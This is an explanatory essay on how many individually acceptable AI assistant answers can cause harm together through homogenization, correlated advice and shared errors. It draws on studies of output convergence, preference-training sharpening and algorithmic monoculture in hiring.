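# Population-scale harms from individually acceptable AI outputs

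## What are population-scale harms, and why does reviewing single answers miss them?

A population-scale harm is a harm that appears across many AI outputs taken together, although each output is acceptable on its own. These outputs come mostly from chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, if students write their essays with an assistant's help, a teacher may find each essay perfectly good but notice, after marking thirty, that they are all more or less the same.

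OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, according to the trade site PPC Land. The two figures can't be added together because many people use both, but a tendency in either system's answers reaches far more people than any human adviser could.

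Most of the checks developers run on AI assistants examine one answer or one conversation at a time. We can call any such check per-output review, whether a person or a program does it. During training, graders (people or other models) compare possible answers to one request and mark the better one. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses a constitution, a long written statement of the values it wants Claude to have. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document plays a crucial part in training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Once a model is in use, filters called classifiers scan conversations for forbidden content.

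Developers also use red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system to find harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bug bounty that pays outsiders for jailbreaks, techniques that get a conversation past the safeguards. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers. These methods suit the harms that developers built them for. Even a single copy of usable instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous, so a check that stops that copy prevents harm.

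### Four routes to harm

Answers that pass one by one can do harm together through a shift in the average, a loss of variety, simultaneous action, or feedback.

A shift in the average occurs when many answers lean slightly the same way. People ask assistants whether to take a new job or how to handle a conflict with a friend, and such questions have no universally right reply. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), researchers took 300,000 real conversations and placed the values Claude expressed on four scales; a scale might run, for example, from emotional warmth at one end to rigour at the other. A reply that is a shade warmer than it might have been is still a good reply. But if the replies to everyone who is hesitating over a job lean a shade towards leaving, some people will leave who would otherwise have stayed, and nobody could point to the conversation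 that did it. (The study measured what Claude expressed. Whether anyone's decision moved is a separate matter.)

Names suggested by AI show how variety can be lost. Schipper (2026), in *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, gave 19 models ten naming briefs, 505 runs in all, and then looked up the most common names on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Programmers created 803 projects called Ledgerly, one of those names, in 2026, up from 10. Schipper had named a word game Glyphfall in February, when GitHub had no project by that name from before 2026. By November it had fifteen, and two of the other developers told Schipper that an AI had come up with the name. Some of the rise must come from people building more projects with AI, but it is hard to believe that this explains an eightyfold increase in one invented word. Ledgerly is a good name for an accounting tool, but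 a poor one when hundreds of other projects already use it.

Correlated advice, meaning the same or similar advice given to many users, can make their choices and mistakes coincide, even if the advice has no slant and no originality is lost. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, reports an experiment in which Cody Collier collected almost 128,000 replies to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. When the question was where to put 10,000 US dollars, 98% of the answers that named any option chose an index fund. That is decent advice, and because such a fund spreads money over a whole market, the agreement may do little damage. When the question was what to study, 90% of answers named computer science. That is reasonable advice for one school-leaver, but a whole cohort that follows it will apply for the same jobs in the same few years. When Collier told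 the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer. Specific detail about a person's situation did change the answer, and Collier ran the models without memory of the user or the standing instructions that a product's maker normally adds, so real conversations probably vary more.

Feedback, usually called performative prediction, occurs when people act on a prediction and so change the thing it predicts. Suppose an assistant uses last month's figures to tell everyone who asks that the local swimming pool is emptiest at eight on Sunday morning. If enough people follow the advice, the pool fills up at eight and the answer becomes false, although it was correct and well sourced when the assistant gave it. A prediction can also become true because people act on it, as when a forecast that shops will run out of rice leads people to buy up the stock.

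Agreement is not harmful in itself. Every assistant should give the same warning about mixing bleach and ammonia, because more varied advice would benefit no one.

### Two deployments that pass the same review

Reviewing outputs one at a time can miss population-scale harms even when the reviewers are careful. Suppose thousands of small manufacturers ask an assistant to recommend a supplier for some part, and ten suppliers are acceptable and equally good in price and quality. In deployment A, the assistant recommends the same supplier every time. In deployment B, it picks one of the ten at random, independently for each buyer.

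1. A per-output rule takes one question and one answer and returns a pass or a fail. It keeps no record of other answers.
2. Each of the ten suppliers is an acceptable answer, so a correct rule passes all ten.
3. Every answer in A names one of the ten, and so does every answer in B.
4. Therefore every answer in A passes and every answer in B passes.
5. Therefore the verdicts cannot tell anyone which deployment produced them.

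Only premise 2 is open to real dispute, because one could write a rule that fails any answer naming A's favourite supplier. That rule would stop A, but there is nothing wrong with recommending that supplier. The rule would therefore also wrongly reject about a tenth of the answers in B, all of them acceptable and word for word the same as answers in A.

A single answer gives no evidence of whether it came from A or B if the reviewer doesn't know which supplier A favours and thinks each is equally likely. That reviewer should expect the first answer to name supplier 4 with probability 1/10 under both A and B. The second answer does give evidence, because it is certain to match the first under A but has only a 1/10 chance of matching under B. The chance of five identical answers in a row under B is 1 in 10,000. A is therefore very easy to catch by comparing answers, but per-output review never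 compares them.

Even if all ten suppliers are equally good, A exposes all its buyers to the same failure. Suppose 10,000 buyers follow the advice, and each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. In both deployments, each buyer faces a 1% risk of losing a supplier, and the expected number of stranded buyers is 100 per year. But in A, all 10,000 are stranded together in an average of one year in a hundred, and none are stranded in the other years. In B, a failure typically strands about 1,000 buyers, who can take their orders to the nine other suppliers. At least before anything fails, no buyer in A has more reason to complain than a buyer in B. Whether A is worse overall depends on whether a joint failure does more harm than the same losses spread out, and sometimes it does not. A could be the better deployment if the part works better when everyone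 has the same one.

Real assistants can behave much like A. In *The Same Dice*, a November 2026 experiment by Artificial Wasteland, forty fresh copies of one Claude model each had to give a number from 1 to 100, and all forty gave 37, which is a perfectly acceptable answer on its own. Spreading buyers across rival companies' models would not necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models on one leaderboard agree 60% of the time when both are wrong.

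A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce after a given prompt. Most research looks at the single most likely continuation or a small set of samples, which Rios-Sialer (2026) calls an incomplete picture in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*. A and B differ only in these probabilities. Rios-Sialer wants AI safety research to treat homogenization, a fall in the variety of what a population writes, thinks or chooses, as a central concern, partly because each narrowing looks small while the cumulative effect could be large. The paper argues for this possible cumulative effect but does not test it, since its experiment is on gender bias in stories about nurses.

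Red teaming shares the difficulty that filters and graders have with a deployment like A, and it also has one of its own. A red team looks for the worst conversation it can provoke, and in A that is a polite recommendation of a sound supplier. Using ten times as many testers, or an automated system that outperforms all of them, would not help, because there is no bad conversation to find. Testers also concentrate on odd and hostile requests, because that is where jailbreaks are, whereas correlated advice comes from the most ordinary questions. And a bounty pays for a conversation that its finder can show to someone. A developer could give a red team a thousand answers to the same ordinary question and offer a reward for any pattern in them, which would be worth doing but would no longer be a search for a bad conversation.

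### Finer rules and wider questions

Sharper rules for reviewing single answers could catch some slants, because each answer leans a little and an attentive grader might notice. For example, if a loaded word appears in every answer about a political party, a grader with a better rubric would catch it in any one of them.

A slant is hard to detect in a single answer when good answers differ for good reasons. Someone in a miserable job, for example, should get a different answer from someone in a merely dull one. Suppose that replies about changing jobs vary along a bell curve, and that a hidden slant has shifted their average by a tenth of a standard deviation. A grader strict enough to flag the most lopsided 5% of unslanted replies would flag about 6% of the slanted ones. A flag is therefore almost no evidence that a particular reply is slanted, and making the grader stricter mainly adds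 false alarms. Averaging 10,000 replies, however, shrinks the random variation by a factor of 100, which leaves the slant ten times as large as the remaining variation.

In the supplier example, reading each answer more closely would not reveal the harm, because the answer that names supplier 4 is the same text in both deployments. A rule could still prevent the harm without detecting it. For example, developers could require every answer to list all ten suppliers. This rule would not distinguish A from B, since both name one supplier at a time. It would rule out both and make answers longer. If buyers tend to call the first supplier listed, it would also move the problem to the order of the list.

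A reviewer could look at one answer and ask what would happen if everybody received it, and a capable model could ask this of its own answers. Anthropic wants Claude to do something similar. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that because people with many different intentions send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They recommend that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most of the senders are probably curious or careful and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. But some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

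Elsewhere in the same document, Askell and colleagues write that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to prefer ways of answering that help people weigh evidence over ones that lead to dependence or to "a homogenization of views". They also warn that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct.

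The exercise with 1,000 users improves on judging each answer by its effect on the one person who asked, and it may be roughly the right test for a shift in the average. It involves estimating the good or harm that the answer does to each sender and adding up the results. The effect of a tiny push on each of a billion people can be added up this way. The supplier example is different because the harm of sending a buyer to supplier 4 depends on how many other buyers went there, so the harm for each buyer can't be estimated without knowing what happened to the rest. The exercise accounts for differences in the users' intentions, but not for their effects on one another.

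Worse, asking "what if everyone got this?" gives the wrong result for B. If everyone received an answer from B that names supplier 4, everyone would depend on supplier 4, which would be bad. But B doesn't give everyone that answer, and the reviewer can only learn this by looking at the other answers, which is no longer reviewing a single answer. A reviewer who asks this question about one answer in isolation must therefore reject both deployments or accept both.

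A model that takes the question seriously also faces a practical problem, which Artificial Wasteland documents. In another condition of the experiment, the copies were told to give a number that few of the others would give. Most looked for something random to use as dice, found a session identifier in their surroundings, and calculated a number from it. All forty had the same identifier, and eighteen gave the number 60. When the instructions revealed that the identifier was shared, the copies avoided the obvious choices but clustered again at 58 and 86. They spread out about as well as dice would only when each copy had something private to use (a token, a name, a shuffled list, or a command that produced random numbers). The copies understood the task well enough, but identical reasoners with identical information reach identical conclusions, including about how to differ from one another.

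Askell and colleagues seem to recognize part of this problem. They note that Claude often has limited context about the broader situation, and that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. If so, Anthropic is better placed than Claude to ask what happens when everyone gets the same answer, because it can check the data.

### How negligible effects add up

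One could still doubt that effects this small matter morally. If no single answer makes anyone noticeably worse off, it can seem odd to say that the answers did harm.

The philosopher Derek Parfit took up this doubt in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubts that the case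 is possible as described. If a victim goes from comfort to agony, some press along the way must have changed how the victim felt, so every press has a chance of being that one, and the torturers are still in the wrong.

The parallel with AI is close but not exact. Parfit's second case is puzzling because a thousand separate people each do almost nothing. A company that runs an assistant sets one policy that produces all the answers, so its position is nearer to that of the torturer in the first case, who turned the switch all thousand times. This makes it harder for the company to shift responsibility for the total harm to others.

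The economist Alfred Kahn's *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) is the better model for users, because they are the ones who make their choices separately. Kahn's example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. Travellers mostly preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, and used the train when the weather stopped everything else. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway without enough income, and it closed. Travellers might well have paid something to keep a service that ran in all weathers, but nobody asked them. Buyers in deployment A are in much the same position, since each decides whether to accept a good recommendation without anyone deciding how many suppliers there should be.

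The third source is a medical paper, *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), in which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, mothers under 30 each had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had about half of the affected babies, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13%. This leads to what Rose called the prevention paradox, that a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering very little to each participant.

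Suppose an AI assistant gives health advice that any doctor would accept but that carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury. If a billion users follow it, about 10,000 will be injured. A developer who followed up 1,000 test users would have a 99% chance of seeing no injuries, and would need to follow up about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A risk that is negligible for each user can therefore cause substantial harm across all users, although the advice may still be good overall if it prevents, for example, 50,000 injuries of another kind.

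Rose also observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies that compared one person with another would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would explain none of the difference between the sick and the well, because everyone smoked. For the same reason, if an assistant gives all its users the same slant, comparing those users with each other will not reveal the slant. Researchers have to compare them with people who do not use the assistant, or with the same people before they started using it.

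### Whose harm it is

In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of AI harm that are often conflated. Individual harm wrongfully sets back an interest of a particular person. Collective harm does so to a group of people, and is the sum of its members' harms. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, such as the integrity of elections, the rule of law or equality, and is more than the sum of what individuals lose. For example, public debate can narrow even in a society where people are content with every answer an assistant has given them.

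These categories do not determine whether per-output review can find a harm. The 10,000 injuries are individual harms, although it may be impossible to tell whether the advice caused any particular one. The nine suppliers that lose their customers in deployment A are harmed as a group. Some societal harms begin with outputs that are plainly faulty. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes the case of Bill Baine, who went months without unemployment benefits because a face-recognition service used by the US government could not verify him. The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the service was introduced. Officials presumed that some of those who stopped receiving benefits were fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were genuine claimants. The damage to public trust went well beyond Baine, but a competent review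 of his case alone would have found the failure.

Smuha argues that law in Western countries mostly protects individuals, including their data, their right not to suffer discrimination, and their right to know when AI is in use. Thomas and Bartolo describe Smuha's comparison of AI harms with pollution. Each release of waste from a refinery may have little effect, but the releases accumulate over years, and a person with asthma cannot easily trace the condition to the refinery. Harm from an opaque AI system that affects people over a long period is similarly hard to prove. EU environmental law has mechanisms for showing harm to society, because many environmental harms would be difficult to challenge through individual rights. The closest equivalent for AI in EU law is the AI Act's category of systemic risk, which applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models.

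## Why do different users get the same answers?

Two people who ask a language model the same open question often get much the same answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, but it puts most of the probability on a few answers. Models from other companies tend to give the same few.

### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this similarity. The researchers gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a story idea, and picked 100 for testing. They ran more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each of those 25 answered every test request 50 times. To compare answers, the researchers used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Two identical texts have a similarity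 score of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When one model answered the same request fifty times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

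These scores make the agreement look larger than it is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to one request share a subject, a language and a rough length. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers in the original data that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, so two models that average 0.71 may agree on little except the topic. Some convergence remains after this correction, since pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time with a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would give that answer. The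 original study also has no human answers to the requests it gave the models.

Asking for a single word makes it possible to compare answers without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked each of 105 models eight times to name an item in each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and cheeses. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and when the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Parikh also compared the answers with records of what people name in the same categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that could be matched.

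To measure how varied the information from chatbots is, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 155 topics to 27 models, using 200 phrasings per topic. They split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same. They then calculated an effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the variety they observed. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 per topic, while the top Google results (40 pages at most) averaged 3,110. The search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than the search results. A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives 18.7% for the second comparison. The count does not measure whether a claim is true or useful,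 so some of the web's extra variety may be nonsense.

Wright and colleagues also found that answers became more varied from one generation to the next in the Llama, Gemma and GPT families, though not in Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Giving a model web pages to draw on made its answers considerably more varied, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

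Other measures have changed differently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked five model families from 2024 to 2026 on 25 features of wording, layout and content. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 features that changed clearly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21, although the overall meaning of their answers became more similar. In Parikh's census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers with successive releases, while the newest generation of Claude gave less conventional ones. So models now seem to mention more facts about a topic than they did, but they have not generally become less predictable when several answers are equally good.

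### Shared training text

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Companies train on many of the same pages, so their base models could easily pick up the same associations.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for favourite answers in three small base models by having each continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, 87% of its continuations called time a river. With the same opening, the other two models called time a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, though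 less consistently. The favourites were therefore present before these models were trained as assistants, and a helpful tone was enough to bring them out.

The researchers also tried to change which metaphors Llama used most by training it on about a thousand example answers. When one of these compared time with a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. The model adopted the odd metaphor only when the training examples included five to seven copies of it. A single example of a comparison that the model already tended to use had a much larger effect, raising that comparison to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic.

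Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reveals and amplifies convergence but hardly introduces it. They do not estimate what percentage of the convergence comes from the base model, and it would be hard to derive one from metaphors on five topics. Recent base models complicate the picture because the web now contains many chatbot conversations, so these models may have learned some of their most common answers from finished assistants. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this happened with Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge.

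### Post-training and typical text

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it then learns to produce the kind of answer that graders mark as better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how graders' preferences can narrow a model's answers even if every grader is sensible and the training works perfectly.

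Their argument starts from the finding in psychology that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Suppose, then, that the score r of an answer y is its real quality q plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and α says how much raters care about typicality. Preference training commonly maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. With the standard penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

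p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Putting the first formula into the second turns the typicality bonus into an extra factor of p(y) to the power α/β. The new probability is then proportional to

p(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. What remains is the base probability raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text at all. Take four equally good answers and suppose that α is twice β, so that γ is 3:

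| Answer | Base probability | Cubed | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The chance that two users get the same answer rises from 30% to 49%, and the share of users who get the fourth answer falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. No user gets a worse answer than before. Cubing would have changed nothing if all four answers had started at 0.25, but it widens any existing lead. An answer that is 10% more likely than another becomes 33% more likely. Sharpening also helps explain why rival companies' models agree. If shared training text gives two base models the same ranking of answers, sharpening pushes both towards the same top answer, even if the companies work independently.

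Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption about raters on 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this preference may be a reasonable liking for clear writing, since equally correct answers can differ in quality. The estimate also uses the average probability per word or word fragment, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The result supports a γ above 1 but doesn't show whether any real assistant has a γ of 3.

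Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched the human ratings less well for answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model scores one of these answers above the others, training will lead the assistant to prefer it.

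The derivation can't fully explain the narrowing, because it concerns training on preferences and much of the narrowing can happen earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage for Olmo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. One variant of the model lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4 points during preference training. A second variant lost 38% and then 23 points. Parikh also found that supervised fine-tuning moved a model furthest towards everyone else's answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage at which variety is lost differs between model families, and some models are too varied for their task. Sharpening also never changes the order of equally good answers, but Fortier and colleagues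 found that the metaphor a base model used most often was not always the one the finished assistant used most often.

The chat format may also contribute. Assistants receive each message wrapped in markers that show who is speaking, and *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that these markers make answers less varied even when sampling is made more random. This fits the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on base models.

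Fully trained assistants can be bad at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls produced the same option when the task was to choose evenly among several. A developer who wanted to spread buyers across ten equally good suppliers could not rely on telling the assistant to pick one at random.

### Models that learn from other models

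Writing millions of example answers by hand is expensive, so developers often have an existing model write them. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and it can pass habits from one company's models to another's. Olmo 3 comes from an American non-profit institute, but the version that lost 62% of its variety learned from 2.3 million examples written by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The version that lost 38% learned from a broader mixture, including answers by several OpenAI models.

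The comparison suggests that two teachers narrow a model more than many do, but it isn't clean, because the second version started from the first and recovered some of the lost variety. By the end of post-training, both had kept little more than a third of the base model's variety. A third Olmo model skipped the imitation of examples and the preference training, went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and kept 93%. But Karouzos and colleagues report that its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while those of the two narrower versions won more than 97% of comparisons.

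Researchers can occasionally trace a pattern in a model's output to particular training examples. Several models often write stories about someone called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If another developer trains a model on that model's fiction, the new model will probably write about Elias too. Nobody outside the companies can do this kind of tracing for the leading commercial models. Jiang and colleagues suggest synthetic data as one possible reason for the similarities they found, but they could not test this.

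### A market with few providers

A few assistants serve most users, and everyone who uses the same model gets answers sampled from much the same probabilities. Adding providers would make answers more varied only to the extent that their models differ.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much AI answers differ in meaning by comparing them sentence by sentence, a method that agreed with human judgments better than whole-text embeddings did. On a scale where 0 means identical, two answers to the same question differed by 0.26 on average if they came from the same model and by 0.32 if they came from different models. Answers drawn at random from all questions differed by 0.56. In their use of headings, however, different models differed almost as much as randomly chosen answers did. People using different assistants may therefore get answers that look quite different but have much the same content.

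Models sold under different brands may also be less independent than they appear. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models.

### Shared mistakes

On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced 33% agreement. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Kim, Garg and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

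Some of this agreement may come from the exams rather than the models. A well-written exam question has a tempting wrong option, which people choose too. If the answer key has an error, the best models would also be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer, which might explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

Using several models to check one another catches fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, but if the mistakes overlap completely, the figure is 5%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge the same claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the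 correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much independent information as 2.18 models with unrelated errors would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) similarly reports that, on open-ended problems in mathematics, code and science, 67 leading models all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest. They almost never all failed on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because at least one of the 67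 was right by chance. Joint failure may only mean that a problem is very hard, and a user who saw 67 different wrong answers would at least have reason to doubt them. It is more worrying when models give the same wrong answer, which is the case Kim, Garg and colleagues measured.

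## When does it do harm that many decisions rest on the same model?

When many decisions rest on one model, or on models with the same blind spots, their errors no longer cancel out. This matters when someone bears the sum of the errors, when the decision-makers compete with one another, or when someone rejected by one decision-maker needs another to judge differently. Often, though, it makes no difference to the people concerned, because they care only whether their own decision was a good one.

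### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose a bank lends against a million houses, and the model that values them is typically wrong by 10%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, they almost cancel, and the average valuation is typically off by only 0.01%. Now suppose that any two errors have a correlation of 0.01. This could happen if 1% of their variance came from something that affects every valuation, such as a slightly optimistic assumption about the housing market. That part of the error is the same for every house, so it doesn't cancel however many houses the bank adds.

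If each of N errors has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of independent errors would have variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent decisions would leave the same uncertainty:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For a million houses and a correlation of r = 0.01 between errors, the effective number is about 100. The average valuation is then typically off by 1%, a hundred times as much as if the errors were independent. Adding another million houses would barely reduce this error, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Nobody would notice the correlation by comparing houses two at a time, because the error on one house barely helps predict the error on another.

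Language models often share far more of their errors than this. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.39 for the panel of nine models that was worth only 2.18 independent ones.

A low effective number is a problem for the bank, but not for individual borrowers. A borrower whose house is misjudged is no worse off if the model misjudges other houses in the same way. Borrowers might even gain from the shared model. If it replaced a million independent valuers who were typically wrong by 20%, each borrower would get a better valuation, while the bank's average would become fifty times less reliable.

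### A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that competing firms can be worse off when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what they used before. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share parts or training data. In the paper's main case, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use either its own recruiter, who ranks candidates independently of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

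A simplified example shows what can go wrong. One applicant is outstanding, and the others are ordinary and equally good. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first half the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
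|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The figure is 35% because a firm that shares the algorithm hires the outstanding applicant 70% of the time if it hires first and never if it hires second. By then, either its rival has hired that applicant or the algorithm has failed to identify them for both firms.

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both switch from recruiters to the algorithm, each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant falls from 37.5% to 35%. Their combined chance falls from 75% to 70%, because two recruiters have two separate chances to notice that person. The combined chance would be highest, at 85%, if one firm used the algorithm and the other a recruiter. That arrangement wouldn't last, because the firm with the recruiter could raise its own chance from 32.5% to 35%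 by switching.

Two firms would both choose the algorithm, and do worse than if both had kept their recruiters, only if the algorithm were somewhat better than a recruiter but not much better. If it found the outstanding applicant less than two-thirds of the time, a firm whose rival used it would keep its own recruiter. If it found that applicant more than three-quarters of the time, the two firms would do better sharing the algorithm than using separate recruiters.

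Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a trap of this kind exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person in either ranking is on average better than the second person in that ranking, which makes a fresh opinion worth having. The other is that a firm that hires after its rival does better if the rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate.

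To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the algorithm improves until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well by adopting it or keeping its recruiter. A firm with a recruiter does better when its rival also uses a recruiter than when its rival uses the algorithm, so both firms are worse off if they both switch than if they both keep their recruiters. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still lose by switching.

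The conditions for harm don't always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a standard model of random rankings in which sharing a ranking makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using its own equally accurate one. The losses they calculate are also small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

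*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is a different Kleinberg) proves a limit on the worst case. If each firm chooses the advice that is best for itself, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice. The proof considers the people whom the firms would hire in that best arrangement. If at least half of their value lies in people whom other firms have already hired, the firms are already getting half. Otherwise, more than half lies in people still available, and any firm that could do better by changing its advice to hire them would already have done so.

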